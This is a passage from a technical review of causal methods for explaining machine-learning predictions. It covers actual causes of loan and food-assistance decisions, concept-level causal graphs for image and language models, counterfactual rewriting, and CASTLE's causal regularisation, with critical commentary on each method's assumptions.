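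False arrows look almost harmless, and Michiels and colleagues suggest that this is because there is no relationship for the surrogate to learn, so the arrow gets a weight near zero. If so, the result applies to arrows between unrelated inputs. Discovery algorithms are more likely to add false arrows between inputs that are associated for some other reason, and the surrogate then learns that association. If a hidden common cause produces the association between X₁ and X₂ and the graph shows X₁ → X₂, the surrogate learns a slope of 1 and the scores at (1, 1) are (1, 0). Without the false arrow, they would be (1/2, 1/2).

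Omitting a cause from the graph also makes the estimated indirect effects less accurate. In a separate test, Michiels and colleagues deleted one of an input's two causes, and the typical error in these estimates was between 74% and 79%, compared with 29% when both causes were present. The scores still added up to the right total, as they do for any graph and any surrogate.

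## Finding the causes of a single prediction

Attribution scores divide a prediction among the inputs, but someone whose loan application a bank has rejected may want to know which facts about them caused the rejection. This differs from asking which features matter in general. Oversleeping generally makes the commuter late, but it didn't cause the lateness on a morning when the commuter got up on time and met heavy traffic. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls the general kind "type causality" and the particular kind "actual causality". Actual causality depends on what happened in the particular case as well as on the causal graph and its equations.

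### Contingencies

The simplest test for an actual cause is the but-for test used in law, which says that A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern illustrates its main weakness with a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so the but-for test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause.

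Halpern's solution is to hold some facts fixed while changing others. Let M be an SCM, u the actual values of its noise terms, and φ the outcome to explain. A set of variables X with actual values x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

```
AC1   X = x and φ both hold in the actual case
AC2   (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ   for some other values x′ and some set W
AC3   no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2
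```

AC2 means that φ fails to occur when we change X to x′ and hold the variables in W at their actual values, w. All the other variables follow their equations. The set W is the contingency. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test.

In the bottle example, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, the bottle breaks no matter which facts we hold fixed. This works only if the model has variables for whose rock hit. With variables for the throws alone, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, and the definition returns the two throws together as one cause. It also returns heavy traffic and oversleeping together as one cause of a commuter's lateness, since the commuter would have been on time only if neither had happened.

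### A loan applicant with a score of 0.66

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, apply this definition to networks whose inputs affect one another. In their running example, a bank's network gives each applicant a default risk between 0 and 1, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high risk. The network has five yes-or-no inputs:

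```
X₁ = U₁                         high income
X₃ = X₁ ⊕ U₃                    high expenses
X₂ = (X₃ and not X₁) ⊕ U₂       negative cashflow
X₅ = U₅                         has a guarantor
X₄ = (X₂ and not X₅) ⊕ U₄       unsecured exposure
```

The U's are noise terms, and ⊕ is "exclusive or", which equals 1 when exactly one of its two sides is 1. A noise term of 1 therefore flips the result of the rule before it.

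One applicant with high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure gets a score of 0.66. This applicant is an exception to two of the rules (U₂ = U₄ = 1). Cashflow is negative despite the high income, and there is no unsecured exposure even though cashflow is negative and there is no guarantor.

To test a change, we set one feature, recompute the features downstream of it with the same noise terms, and run the network on the result:

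| Change | Held fixed | New inputs (X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄, X₅) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | High risk (0.66) |
| Income not high | Nothing | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | High risk |
| Expenses not high | Nothing | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | Low risk (0.41) |
| Cashflow not negative | Nothing | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | High risk |
| Cashflow not negative | X₄ = 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | Low risk |
| Unsecured exposure | Nothing | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | High risk |
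| Guarantor | Nothing | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | High risk |

High expenses pass the but-for test, so they are a cause. Negative cashflow is also a cause, but only under the contingency that unsecured exposure stays absent. No contingency makes any of the other three features a cause, and no larger set of features is minimal.

Telling the applicant to act on the second cause would be poor advice, because according to the equations, fixing the cashflow would bring on unsecured exposure and the score would stay high. In a similar example from Halpern, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poisoning fixed, the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival, which most people would find odd. Halpern suggests ruling out contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened. Strobel and colleagues don't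 add this restriction, but their method reports the smallest contingency for each cause, so a user can see which causes need one.

### Searching for every minimal cause

Each feature can be part of the candidate cause, part of the contingency, or free to follow its equation, so n features allow up to 3ⁿ combinations. Halpern proved that deciding whether even a single value is an actual cause is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Strobel and colleagues avoid testing most combinations one by one:

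1. Take candidate causes in order of size, starting with single features. Skip any candidate that contains a cause already found, because it can't be minimal.
2. Set the candidate's features to their opposite values and mark every other feature "undecided", meaning that it may either follow its equation or stay at its actual value.
3. Compute an interval that covers every value each feature could take.
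4. Pass these intervals through the network to get a lower and an upper bound on the score.
5. If the whole range is high risk, discard this group of contingencies. If the whole range is low risk, the candidate is a cause.
6. If the range includes both, pick an undecided feature and split the group in two, with the feature following its equation in one half and held at its actual value in the other. Repeat from step 3 for each half.

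Step 3 requires versions of the logical rules that accept fractions. Strobel and colleagues use 1 − a for "not a", ab for "a and b", a + b − ab for "a or b", and a + b − 2ab for "exclusive or". These agree with ordinary logic when a and b are 0 or 1.

The guarantor is one candidate cause. If the applicant had one, unsecured exposure would be 1 by its equation or 0 if held fixed, so its interval runs from 0 to 1. The score then lies between 0.35 and 0.83, which is too wide a range to show whether the applicant would still be high risk. Splitting unsecured exposure into 0 and 1 leaves two definite inputs, and both are high risk, so the guarantor is not a cause. The bound of 0.35 was lower than either real score because interval arithmetic doesn't account for how quantities are related. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, it puts x + (1 − x) between 0 and 2, although the sum is always 1.

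The search keeps going after it finds a cause, so it returns all the minimal causes, each with a smallest contingency. On every problem that both methods finished, its answers matched those of a brute-force search. The comparison used random SCMs, with nine runs per size and a limit of 180 seconds. The table shows median running times in seconds:

| Features | Strobel and colleagues | Brute force | Heuristic search |
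|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 92.0 | All timed out |
| 28 | 34.5 | All timed out | All timed out |
| 30 | 122.3 (a third timed out) | All timed out | All timed out |

The heuristic comes from *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025). It isn't guaranteed to find every cause, but it is faster and can handle models with randomness and with more than two values per variable. With 28 features there are about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations, so most of the saving in computation comes from discarding large groups early. In the worst case, the new method would examine nearly twice as many groups as there are combinations.

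Of the 115 runs that finished, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one, and 18.3% had none. An explanation that includes only the first cause found would therefore often be incomplete. In these tests, a change counted as a cause only if it moved the network's output by more than 0.3, and in some runs no change did.

A complete list can also be useless because it is too long and its causes are too complicated. The runs produced 10,885 minimal causes, of which only 1.7% involved one or two features and about 40% involved more than eight. Few people would accept "these nine facts together, while those four stay as they are" as an explanation, let alone a hundred such explanations. Strobel and colleagues let users cap the size of the causes, which helps, but the method doesn't rank the remaining causes by how useful they are to a person.

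### Flagging food-assistance cases for review

Strobel and colleagues also tried the method on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. Officials reinvestigate a sample of households to check whether the original decisions about their benefits were correct. The researchers trained a network on 30,639 households to predict which reviews would find an error, then asked why it flagged particular households.

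The SCM comes from the federal regulations instead of being learned from data. It has 20 yes-or-no features. Ten are basic facts, such as whether the household includes an elderly member, and the other ten are derived from these using "and", "or" and "not", such as whether the household passes the asset test. The flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles, and the method explained each in about five seconds.

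The researchers then removed all the arrows and repeated the search, as if the features were independent. The median number of causes per profile rose from 23 to 50, partly because the search could no longer carry a change in one basic fact through to the features derived from it, and had to list those features separately, in many combinations.

Of the 1,118 causes found without the arrows, Strobel and colleagues classify 167 (14.9%) as spurious under their SCM. They made each change, let the derived features recompute with nothing held fixed, and checked whether the household was still flagged. This test is stricter than the definition of a cause they adopt, because AC2 lets us hold other features at their actual values. Holding all of them fixed gives the network the same input that removed the flag in the search without arrows. All 167 therefore meet AC2 under the SCM, and can fail to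 be causes only by not being minimal.

In the loan example, negative cashflow would be "spurious" by this test, because unsecured exposure appears when nothing is held fixed, yet it is one of the two actual causes that the method finds. The 14.9% is better understood as the share of changes that would not work if the household's other features followed the rules, rather than the share of false causes. In the random SCMs the figure was 5.0%, while 74.3% of the causes found without arrows would change the prediction but were larger than necessary.

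Another problem with the SNAP graph is that many of its arrows stand for definitions. For example, one feature is the negation of another. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, warn against including logically related variables because some interventions on them are meaningless, such as making someone say "hello" loudly without saying "hello". Two of the basic facts, whether the household's assets are at most $2,750 and whether they are at most $4,250, are also logically related, though the SCM has no arrow between them. The search may set the first to yes and the second to no, a combination no household could have.

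Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, point out that changing a quantity defined by other quantities is also ambiguous. Total cholesterol can fall because the harmful kind fell or because the beneficial kind did, and these have opposite effects on the arteries. Likewise, if a reported cause is "the household is eligible", it isn't clear what would have to be different. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that a caseworker could not change such a feature directly.

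The causes also explain why the network flagged a household, not why an error occurred. The network classified 62.8% of test households correctly, compared with 60.3% for always predicting "no error", so knowing why it flagged a household is weak evidence about whether anyone made a mistake.

### What the equations assume

The method takes the SCM as given, and Strobel and colleagues did not test it with a partly wrong one. They suggest that users could learn the SCM from data, but even with a perfectly learned graph, users would still have to assume the SCM's equations. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proves that a causal graph and its probabilities constrain what would have happened in a particular case but do not determine it.

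A second loan applicant from the same paper has high expenses, a guarantor and unsecured exposure, does not have a high income or negative cashflow, and is high risk. The method reports two causes: the lack of a high income on its own, and high expenses together with unsecured exposure. Income is a cause only because a high income would have lowered this applicant's expenses. If we hold expenses at their actual level, the applicant stays high risk even with a high income.

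It is strange that a higher income would lower someone's expenses, given that high income usually raises them in this model. The reason is the exclusive or. This applicant is an exception to the rule at a low income (U₃ = 1), so the equation makes the applicant an exception at a high income as well. Suppose that U₃ is 1 for 20% of applicants. Then 80% of people with high incomes have high expenses, and 20% of everyone else. A different equation gives the same percentages:

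```
V is a random number between 0 and 1
X₃ = 1 if V < 0.8, for applicants with a high income
X₃ = 1 if V < 0.2, for everyone else
```

Under this equation, anyone who spends heavily on a low income would also spend heavily on a high one, which is more plausible. Income alone is no longer a cause for the second applicant. The minimal causes are three pairs: income with expenses, income with unsecured exposure, and expenses with unsecured exposure. The search finds the same three pairs when it doesn't use the graph.

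The two equations predict the same data, both for observed applicants and in an experiment that randomises their incomes. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes families of SCMs over binary variables that give the same observational and experimental results but different probabilities that one variable would have flipped if another had been different. The list is therefore guaranteed to be complete and minimal only under the chosen equations. This is less of a problem for the SNAP study because its derived features follow from written rules and have no noise terms, although the SCM leaves out deductions, state waivers and some special cases.

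The restriction to yes-or-no features also matters because income and expenses are amounts, and a threshold hides how large a change would be needed. Continuous features have infinitely many possible values, so the search could not list every case, and someone would have to decide which changes to allow. Image explainers, such as the one in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023), avoid needing a graph by assuming that pixels do not affect one another, but the paper warns that this assumption can give inaccurate results for tabular data.

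### CENNET

Isozaki, Yamamoto and Noda (2025), in *A Model of Causal Explanation on Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, explain individual predictions without a supplied graph. Their method, CENNET, runs a version of the PC algorithm for each neuron in the last hidden layer and keeps the inputs that share an edge with that neuron. The network's output is a weighted sum of these neurons. When Isozaki and colleagues ran the search on the output directly, it missed some inputs that they knew to be relevant.

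To explain one prediction, CENNET scores each value, or combination of values, among the inputs it kept. Apart from a constant, the score of a combination v is

Σᵢ wᵢnᵢ × log[P(n̄ᵢ | v) / P(n̄ᵢ)]

where nᵢ is the neuron's activation, wᵢ is its weight in the output, and n̄ᵢ is the band (such as low, medium or high) that the activation falls into. The sum includes only neurons for which the logarithm is positive. For example, if a neuron is in its current band in 25% of all cases but in 75% of cases with v, the logarithm is log 3, or about 1.1. Scoring combinations is a real advantage when inputs matter only jointly, as with two coins and an outcome that depends on whether they differ.

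Isozaki and colleagues tested CENNET on data simulated from four expert-built causal networks, in ten settings that each used a different variable as the outcome. They measured how highly each method ranked the outcome's direct causes, and CENNET did best in seven settings. For one weather variable, CENNET gave the direct causes an average rank of 1.4, compared with 7.7 for SHAP. It did much worse than LIME, another attribution method, in two medical settings, with average ranks of 28.3 against 7.0 and 3.8 against 1.0. The comparison somewhat favoured CENNET, because the researchers scored combinations of inputs for the other methods by adding up the scores of single inputs.

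More fundamentally, this benchmark treats the direct causes of the outcome Y as the right answer, although CENNET is meant to explain the prediction Ŷ. In one medical setting, the inputs included heart rate, which is an effect of the outcome. If the network relied on it, an accurate explanation would rank it highly and do worse on the benchmark. The results therefore show that CENNET often finds direct causes in the simulated world, but not how well it describes the network. CENNET also never changes an input and runs the network again, so a high score does not establish that changing the input would have changed the prediction.

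## Causal graphs over interpretable features and a model's prediction

The loan and food-assistance examples had inputs that people can name, such as income or a household's assets. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and a list of the pixels that caused a prediction would help few people. Sani and colleagues therefore connect the prediction to named concepts in a mixed graph, like the one in the commuter example, and learn its arrows from data.

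### From pixels to concepts

Let X be the pixels of an image and Z = (Z₁, …, Zₚ) its labels, such as "has a curved beak" or "fluid around the lung". The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network to predict the outcome Y from X, and record its prediction Ŷ for each image.
2. Make a table with a row for each image, a column for each concept and a column for Ŷ. The table leaves out the pixels and Y.
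3. Run FCI on the table, with the constraint that Ŷ cannot affect any concept.
4. Read the edges at Ŷ. As before, Zᵢ → Ŷ marks a cause, Zᵢ ∘→ Ŷ only a possible one, and Zᵢ ↔ Ŷ a hidden common cause.

Sani and colleagues use FCI rather than PC because a list of concepts is rarely complete. They assume that

Ŷ ≈ g(Z̃₁, …, Z̃ₛ, ε)

where the Z̃'s are all the relevant concepts, labelled or not, and ε is independent noise. The network itself has no noise, so ε stands for whatever the pixels contain that the concepts leave out.

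*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) splits the single arrow from a concept to Ŷ into three parts: a causal model of how the concepts affect one another, a mapping from concepts to pixels, and the network.

An auditor needs only the labels and the stored predictions, so a company could allow this kind of audit while keeping its network secret.

### Bars, circles and rectangles

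Sani and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated person who looks at black-and-white pictures and either responds (Y = 1) or doesn't. With σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), the equations are:

```
U₁, U₂ = independent random numbers between 0 and 1
H = 1 with probability U₁                         horizontal bar
V = 1 with probability 1 − U₁                     vertical bar
C = 1 with probability U₂                         circle
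R = 1 with probability σ(0.75H + 0.5C)            rectangle
Y = 1 with probability σ(−0.5 + 2.5V + 1.75C)     response
```

Only vertical bars and circles affect the response. The researchers generated 5,000 images and trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on the pixels. It classified 81% of 2,000 test images correctly, close to the maximum of 81.4% possible under the equations. Always predicting a response would give 75.3% accuracy.

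They then left circles out of the concept list, as if nobody had thought to label them, and ran FCI on H, V, R and Ŷ. It returned vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction, and R ↔ Ŷ. We can follow how it gets there:

1. Horizontal bars and the prediction are independent once we know about vertical bars. FCI didn't have to condition on rectangles to find this, so R is a collider between H and Ŷ. That puts an arrowhead at R, which means that rectangles don't affect the prediction.
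2. Vertical bars and rectangles are independent once we know about horizontal bars. FCI didn't have to condition on Ŷ to find this, so Ŷ is a collider between V and R, which puts an arrowhead at Ŷ.
3. The edge between R and Ŷ now has an arrowhead at both ends, so the two must have a hidden common cause.

That hidden cause is the circle. A researcher can't identify it from FCI's output, but can tell from the edge that the concept list is missing something the network uses.

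The warning depends on having a label for horizontal bars. If that label were missing too, V, R and Ŷ would all stay associated, and FCI would return R ∘→ Ŷ, which marks rectangles as a possible cause of the prediction.

It also depends on a surprisingly weak association. Sani and colleagues describe the other shapes as highly correlated with the prediction, but their equations imply that the person responds to 75.6% of pictures with a rectangle and 74.8% of those without one. The difference is small because two effects nearly cancel. Circles make both rectangles and responses more likely. Horizontal bars also make rectangles more likely, but they tend to appear without vertical bars, which makes responses less likely.

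For a network that predicts a response whenever there is a vertical bar or a circle, the figures are 76.0% and 73.2%. A test at the 5% level on 5,000 images would miss that difference about 43% of the time. In those cases, FCI would delete the edge between R and Ŷ, removing the evidence of the missing circle.

### Birds and chest X-rays

Two studies on real images followed the same procedure:

| | Birds | Chest X-rays |
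|---|---|---|
| Images | 3,538 | 239 |
| Prediction | One of 9 groups of species | Pneumonia or not |
| Test accuracy | 86.57% | 74.55% |
| Concepts | 26, merged from 312 yes-or-no labels | 7 findings from radiologists' reports |
| Bootstrap runs | 50 | 100 |
| Most stable edges into Ŷ | Wing shape, wing pattern, tail shape | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration, effusion (fluid around the lung) |

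With only 50 X-rays held out for testing, the second accuracy has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

Sani and colleagues find these results plausible, though they say they are not experts on birds or lungs. But their measure of stability counts Zᵢ → Ŷ and Zᵢ ∘→ Ŷ together, and the second, weaker edge is compatible with no effect. A concept can therefore be a very stable "possible cause" without being a cause. In the X-ray study, the edges from the three main findings switched between the two types from run to run.

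The most obvious hidden common cause in the bird study is species, which determines wing shape, throat colour and many unlabelled traits. If the network recognised gulls by the sea behind them, wing shape would still be associated with its predictions. A useful control would be to run FCI again with the true class Y in place of Ŷ. Since the network is usually right, the two graphs could look much the same, and edges in both would be weak evidence about this network in particular.

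The X-ray study has a more serious problem. The researchers used images whose reports mentioned no findings as controls, so every control has a zero for all seven concepts. Any image with atelectasis or effusion therefore comes from the pneumonia group. A network that separated the two groups by some unlabelled difference, such as the type of scanner, would also make predictions that correlated with these findings. The three stable findings may simply be the most common ones in the sample.

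Labels can also be too coarse. In the bird study, Sani and colleagues merged grey, black and brown into one "dark" category because rare combinations of values make the tests unreliable. If the network distinguishes grey birds from black ones, other traits of black birds will remain associated with its predictions even among "dark" birds. FCI may then keep edges for traits that the network ignores.

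They also compared the method with LIME and SHAP on selected images. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one image and highlights the patches that mattered. Both methods highlighted much of the bird or large parts of the lung, which doesn't reveal whether the network used the shape of a wing or its pattern. That is a fair criticism of pixel maps, but the graph differed from the other methods in two ways. It used causal discovery, and it also had human labels, which they lacked. Applying SHAP to a model that predicts Ŷ from the same 26 labels would have shown how much causal discovery adds.

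### When the inputs determine the prediction

A graph that contains every pixel instead of the labels leaves out nothing relevant to the prediction. Sani and colleagues note that the prediction is an exact function of the pixels, so the pixels and the prediction can have no hidden common cause, and observing an image gives the same prediction as setting its pixels by hand.

But independence tests rely on noise, and an exact function has none. Suppose we add a third input, X₃ = X₂ + N₃, to World B, in which X₁ affects X₂. The network ignores X₃, so the prediction is still (X₁ + X₂)/2. PC correctly removes the edges X₁ – X₃ and X₃ – Ŷ after conditioning on X₂. It then tests X₂ against X₃, conditioning on X₁ and Ŷ. Those two values fix X₂ exactly, because X₂ = 2Ŷ − X₁. Since X₂ can't vary, it can't be associated with X₃, and PC deletes the true edge X₂ – X₃.

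We can avoid this error by never conditioning on Ŷ when testing two inputs, which is safe because Ŷ doesn't affect them. But this doesn't help with inputs that duplicate one another. If two neighbouring pixels always match, neither adds information about the prediction once we know the other. PC then removes both edges to Ŷ, even if the network uses both pixels.

The occasional flat tyre in the commuter's story prevented a similar error. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which X determines Y exactly, and PC leaves Z with no cause. Researchers have adapted PC to detect exact relations, but according to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), the adapted methods still return equivalence classes and don't allow for hidden confounders, which were the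 reason for using FCI.

Human labels mostly avoid the problem because they leave out so much, but the omissions create hidden confounders. A complete list of concepts would remove those confounders but bring Ŷ close to an exact function of the labels.

### Chains of rewritten texts

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, apply a similar idea to language models. They want the graph to describe how the model itself gets from a text to a prediction, so their concepts are the model's own readings of the text rather than human labels. The same model carries out nearly every step:

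1. It classifies each text. Its predictions replace the true labels from then on.
2. It compares small batches of texts and proposes concepts that distinguish the predicted classes.
3. It labels each text by stating, for every concept, which classes the concept supports there. In a medical text, "headache" might support migraine only, or migraine and sinusitis, or be absent.
4. It rewrites the texts to produce combinations of concepts that are rare in the original data, then labels and classifies the new texts.
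5. An algorithm called σ-CG learns a graph from the resulting table, with the constraint that Ŷ affects nothing.

The researchers chose σ-CG because it permits cycles. A model's interpretation of fatigue might depend on its interpretation of fever and vice versa, and a DAG can't represent this mutual dependence.

The rewriting in step 4 works in chains of 11 rounds, each starting from one original text. In every round, the procedure goes through the concepts in turn, picks a class at random, and asks the model to add or remove the link between concept and class. For example, it might ask for sensitivity to light to count less towards migraine, and the model might delete a remark that the headache gets worse in the light. The procedure accepts a rewrite only if

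- the target concept changed as requested, and
- no more than one or two other concepts changed (the researchers used both limits).

After a rejection, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. An accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next change. With five concepts, one text can produce up to 55 new texts.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied this to Gemini-2-Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B. The tasks were diagnosing migraine, sinusitis or influenza from 1,448 synthetic patient descriptions, judging whether 2,096 film reviews were positive, and choosing the better of two answers to Reddit questions. For the last task they built a separate graph for each question, because the reasons for preferring a recipe have little to do with those for preferring a piece of code.

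There is no true graph to compare with, so they tested how well a concept's or a prediction's direct causes in the graph predict it. The table shows the accuracy of logistic regression in predicting Ŷ from those direct causes. The figures in brackets are averages over sets of concepts that leave out at least one of them:

| Model | Diagnosis | Film reviews | Choosing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
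| Gemini-2-Flash | 0.67 (0.61) | 0.80 (0.77) | 0.79 (0.74) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.67 (0.59) | 0.84 (0.78) | 0.83 (0.78) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 (0.56) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.62) |
| Guessing | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The direct causes did better than the average alternative every time, but usually by only a few points. In diagnosis, they predicted the model's answer about two times in three, so either the graph or the regression misses much of what determines the answer.

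A concept that merely accompanies the real cause could also pass this test. A random split can put rewrites of the same text in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier.

The researchers also checked whether the graphs stabilized as the chains grew. For diagnosis and film reviews, the graphs for Gemini and Qwen eventually stopped changing. The main text reports this as the general result, but according to the appendix, the GPT-OSS graphs kept differing by a few edges. As with a bootstrap, stability can't rule out a bias in the procedure, because all the rewrites come from that same procedure.

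### Computation or stated associations

It is doubtful that these graphs show how a model reaches its prediction, because the model labels the concepts in one run and classifies the text in another. A label written in the first run can't affect a prediction made in the second. The text is a common cause of both, and no independence test could control for it, since every text is different and holding it fixed leaves nothing to vary. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues instead assume that the text affects the prediction only through the concepts. An arrow from "fever" to the prediction therefore describes the model's computation only if the model evaluates fever the same way when it isn't asked to label it, and then uses the result to make its prediction.

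The labels also come close to containing the answer. The model records which diseases a fever supports, as well as whether a fever is present. Predicting its diagnosis from these labels tests whether its answers are consistent with one another. For film reviews, the models' proposed concepts include "Enjoyment", "Recommendation" and "OverallQuality", which are nearly paraphrases of a positive review.

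The rewriting is the best part of the method, because it changes the text and runs the classifier again. If a model's diagnosis depended on the word "throbbing" and not on sensitivity to light, rewrites that removed the sensitivity to light and kept the word would weaken the false association between that symptom and the diagnosis. However, the instructions name the class that the rewrite should favour, so the model generates its own version of a typical migraine headache and then classifies whether the text describes migraine. The worked example in the researchers' prompt is meant to change only the headache, but the sample answer adds a one-sided, throbbing headache that gets worse in light, and sensitivity to light is a separate concept in all three models' lists.

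On the diagnosis task, the models found nearly the same concepts: fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion, light sensitivity and, for two of them, fatigue. These match symptoms in the SCM that generated the texts, which comes from *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026). The match is good evidence that the models can identify what varies in the data, but weaker evidence about what they use. In that SCM the arrows run from disease to symptom, so changing a symptom would never change the disease, although it should change an accurate model's diagnosis.

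The second acceptance rule causes a different problem. Suppose that adding a fever to a text changes the model's reading of fatigue in 80% of cases and of congestion in 80%, independently, and that the rule allows only one other concept to change. The rule then rejects the 64% of rewrites in which both change. In the accepted rewrites, fatigue changes only 44% of the time, so the effect of fever looks about half as strong as it is. Fatigue and congestion also never change together in these rewrites, so they seem to suppress each other, although neither affects the other. Asking the model to try again with fewer side effects probably makes this bias worse. The limit prevents rewrites that change everything at once, but it also removes evidence of the dependencies that the graph should show.

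σ-CG also receives all the rewrites in one table. Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, recommend that anyone who pools data from different experiments add variables recording which experiment each row came from, so that the algorithm can separate the experimenter's influence from the variables' own effects. The chains would allow this, because the researchers know which concept each rewrite targeted. It would not make the rows independent, though. Fifty-five rewrites of one patient description contain much less information than 55 patients, and an ordinary independence test would be far too confident.

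Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a model's labels and rewrites may carry through to the graph, and suggest human audits or checks by other models. Labelling with a different model would at least show whether the arrows remain when the classifier does not supply the labels itself.

### Editing the input

The rewrites provide more direct evidence than the graph on the narrower question of which concepts affect the prediction. Each rewrite comes with predictions from before and after the change. Averaging the differences for one concept estimates its effect on Ŷ without any independence tests, provided that the rewrites changed only that concept and the things it affects.

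With raw inputs, such experiments are easy. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, mask one input or patch of pixels at a time and measure how much the prediction error rises:

Δεᵢ = L(y, f(X without i)) − L(y, f(X))

where L is the model's loss function. They rescale these scores to add up to 1 and train a second network to predict them, so that explaining a new case is fast. Their definition of a cause comes from the economist Clive Granger and requires that no relevant variable is missing. That is usually hard to guarantee, but Schwab and Karlen point out that a program's output depends only on its inputs. Their score still measures usefulness rather than influence. If the true value is 10 and masking an input moves the prediction from 12 to 8, the squared error is 4 both times and the input scores zero.

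Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, estimate each raw input's effect on the output from recorded cases, adjusting statistically for the other inputs. Each input must therefore vary enough among otherwise similar cases, which neighbouring pixels rarely do. They also assume that one can run the model on any input, in which case one could set the input directly instead of relying on recorded cases.

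Concepts are harder to edit than pixels. *OCCAM* (2026) removes one concept at a time from an image and measures the change in the classifier's score, but the gap has to be filled, and the classifier may respond to whatever fills it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measured the same kind of side effect in text while studying reward models, which score a language model's responses to help train it. When GPT-4o was asked to change one attribute of a text and nothing else, it also corrected typos.

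To fix this, they rewrite each text twice, first changing the attribute and then changing it back, and compare the two rewrites, which have both had the same accidental corrections. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked whether starting with a vowel affects the score, which it shouldn't. One such review scored −7.6, its rewrite without the initial vowel −5.6, and the version with the vowel restored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the error of the single rewrite grew with the number of typos, as did the error of comparing reviews with and without the vowel, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

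Rewriting twice works if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score is additive. Corrected typos probably meet both conditions. But if a rewriter adds light sensitivity whenever it adds a migraine headache, and removes it again afterwards, the conditions aren't met and rewriting twice would leave that error in place.

Toker and colleagues found that edits by language models can be poor evidence of how a concept affects a model's prediction. They generated texts from known SCMs, changed one concept, updated the variables that depend on it, and generated each text again with the same author and outline. This gave them a reference value for each concept's effect. Estimates from rewrites had an average error of 0.55, where 0 is perfect. Matching, which looks for an otherwise similar existing text with the desired concept value, had an error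 of 0.34. On the diagnosis data the gap was wider, 0.67 against 0.36. The comparison favours matching somewhat, because the matched texts came from the same generator as the reference texts.

An edit is better evidence than a learned graph when the auditor can run the model, the question is about Ŷ, and someone has checked what the edit changed without relying on the model. As with the loan applicant's income, the auditor also has to decide whether an edit to a concept should change the concept's effects too. Sani and colleagues propose testing their graphs with edits that include those effects, such as an X-ray altered to show fluid along with the changes the fluid would cause in a patient. They expect image generators to make such edits practical.

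Observational discovery remains useful when a hospital will share predictions but not its network, or when nobody can edit a concept convincingly. It can also reveal that a concept has been overlooked, which editing can't do because auditors edit only the concepts they think of. An auditor who had forgotten about circles would not have tried erasing one, but the edge R ↔ Ŷ still showed that something was missing.

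## Networks trained to predict and to learn a causal graph together

Sani and colleagues fit their graph to a trained network, so the graph can't change how the network predicts. Other researchers make the graph part of the network, hoping it will make the predictor rely on real causes. Some also treat good predictions as a sign that the graph is right.

### CASTLE

In *CASTLE*, Kyono, Zhang and van der Schaar (2020) use causal discovery as regularisation, which means restricting a network during training so that it doesn't fit chance patterns in a small dataset. They reason that a predictor that relies on the direct causes of Y should need fewer examples than one that has to sort through everything correlated with Y.

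With d inputs, CASTLE trains d + 1 sub-networks, one for each input and one for the target Y. Each sub-network predicts its variable from all the others, and its weights on that variable are held at zero so it can't copy that variable to its output. The sub-networks have separate first and output layers but share the hidden layers in between.

The graph comes from the first layers. Let θᵢⱼₖ be the weight from variable i to neuron j in the sub-network that predicts variable k. The strength of the arrow from i to k is then

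wᵢₖ = √(Σⱼ θᵢⱼₖ²)

If this is zero, the sub-network for k doesn't use i at all. With these strengths collected in a matrix W, and N rows of data, CASTLE minimises

(1/N) Σ (Y − Ŷ)² + λ(L + R + βV)

- L adds up the average squared errors of all d + 1 sub-networks, including the one for Y.
- R is the square of the NOTEARS acyclicity function.
- V adds up the sizes of the first-layer weights, which pushes weak arrows towards zero.

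The error on Y therefore counts twice, once in L and once in the first term. Kyono and colleagues set λ to 1 in their experiments.

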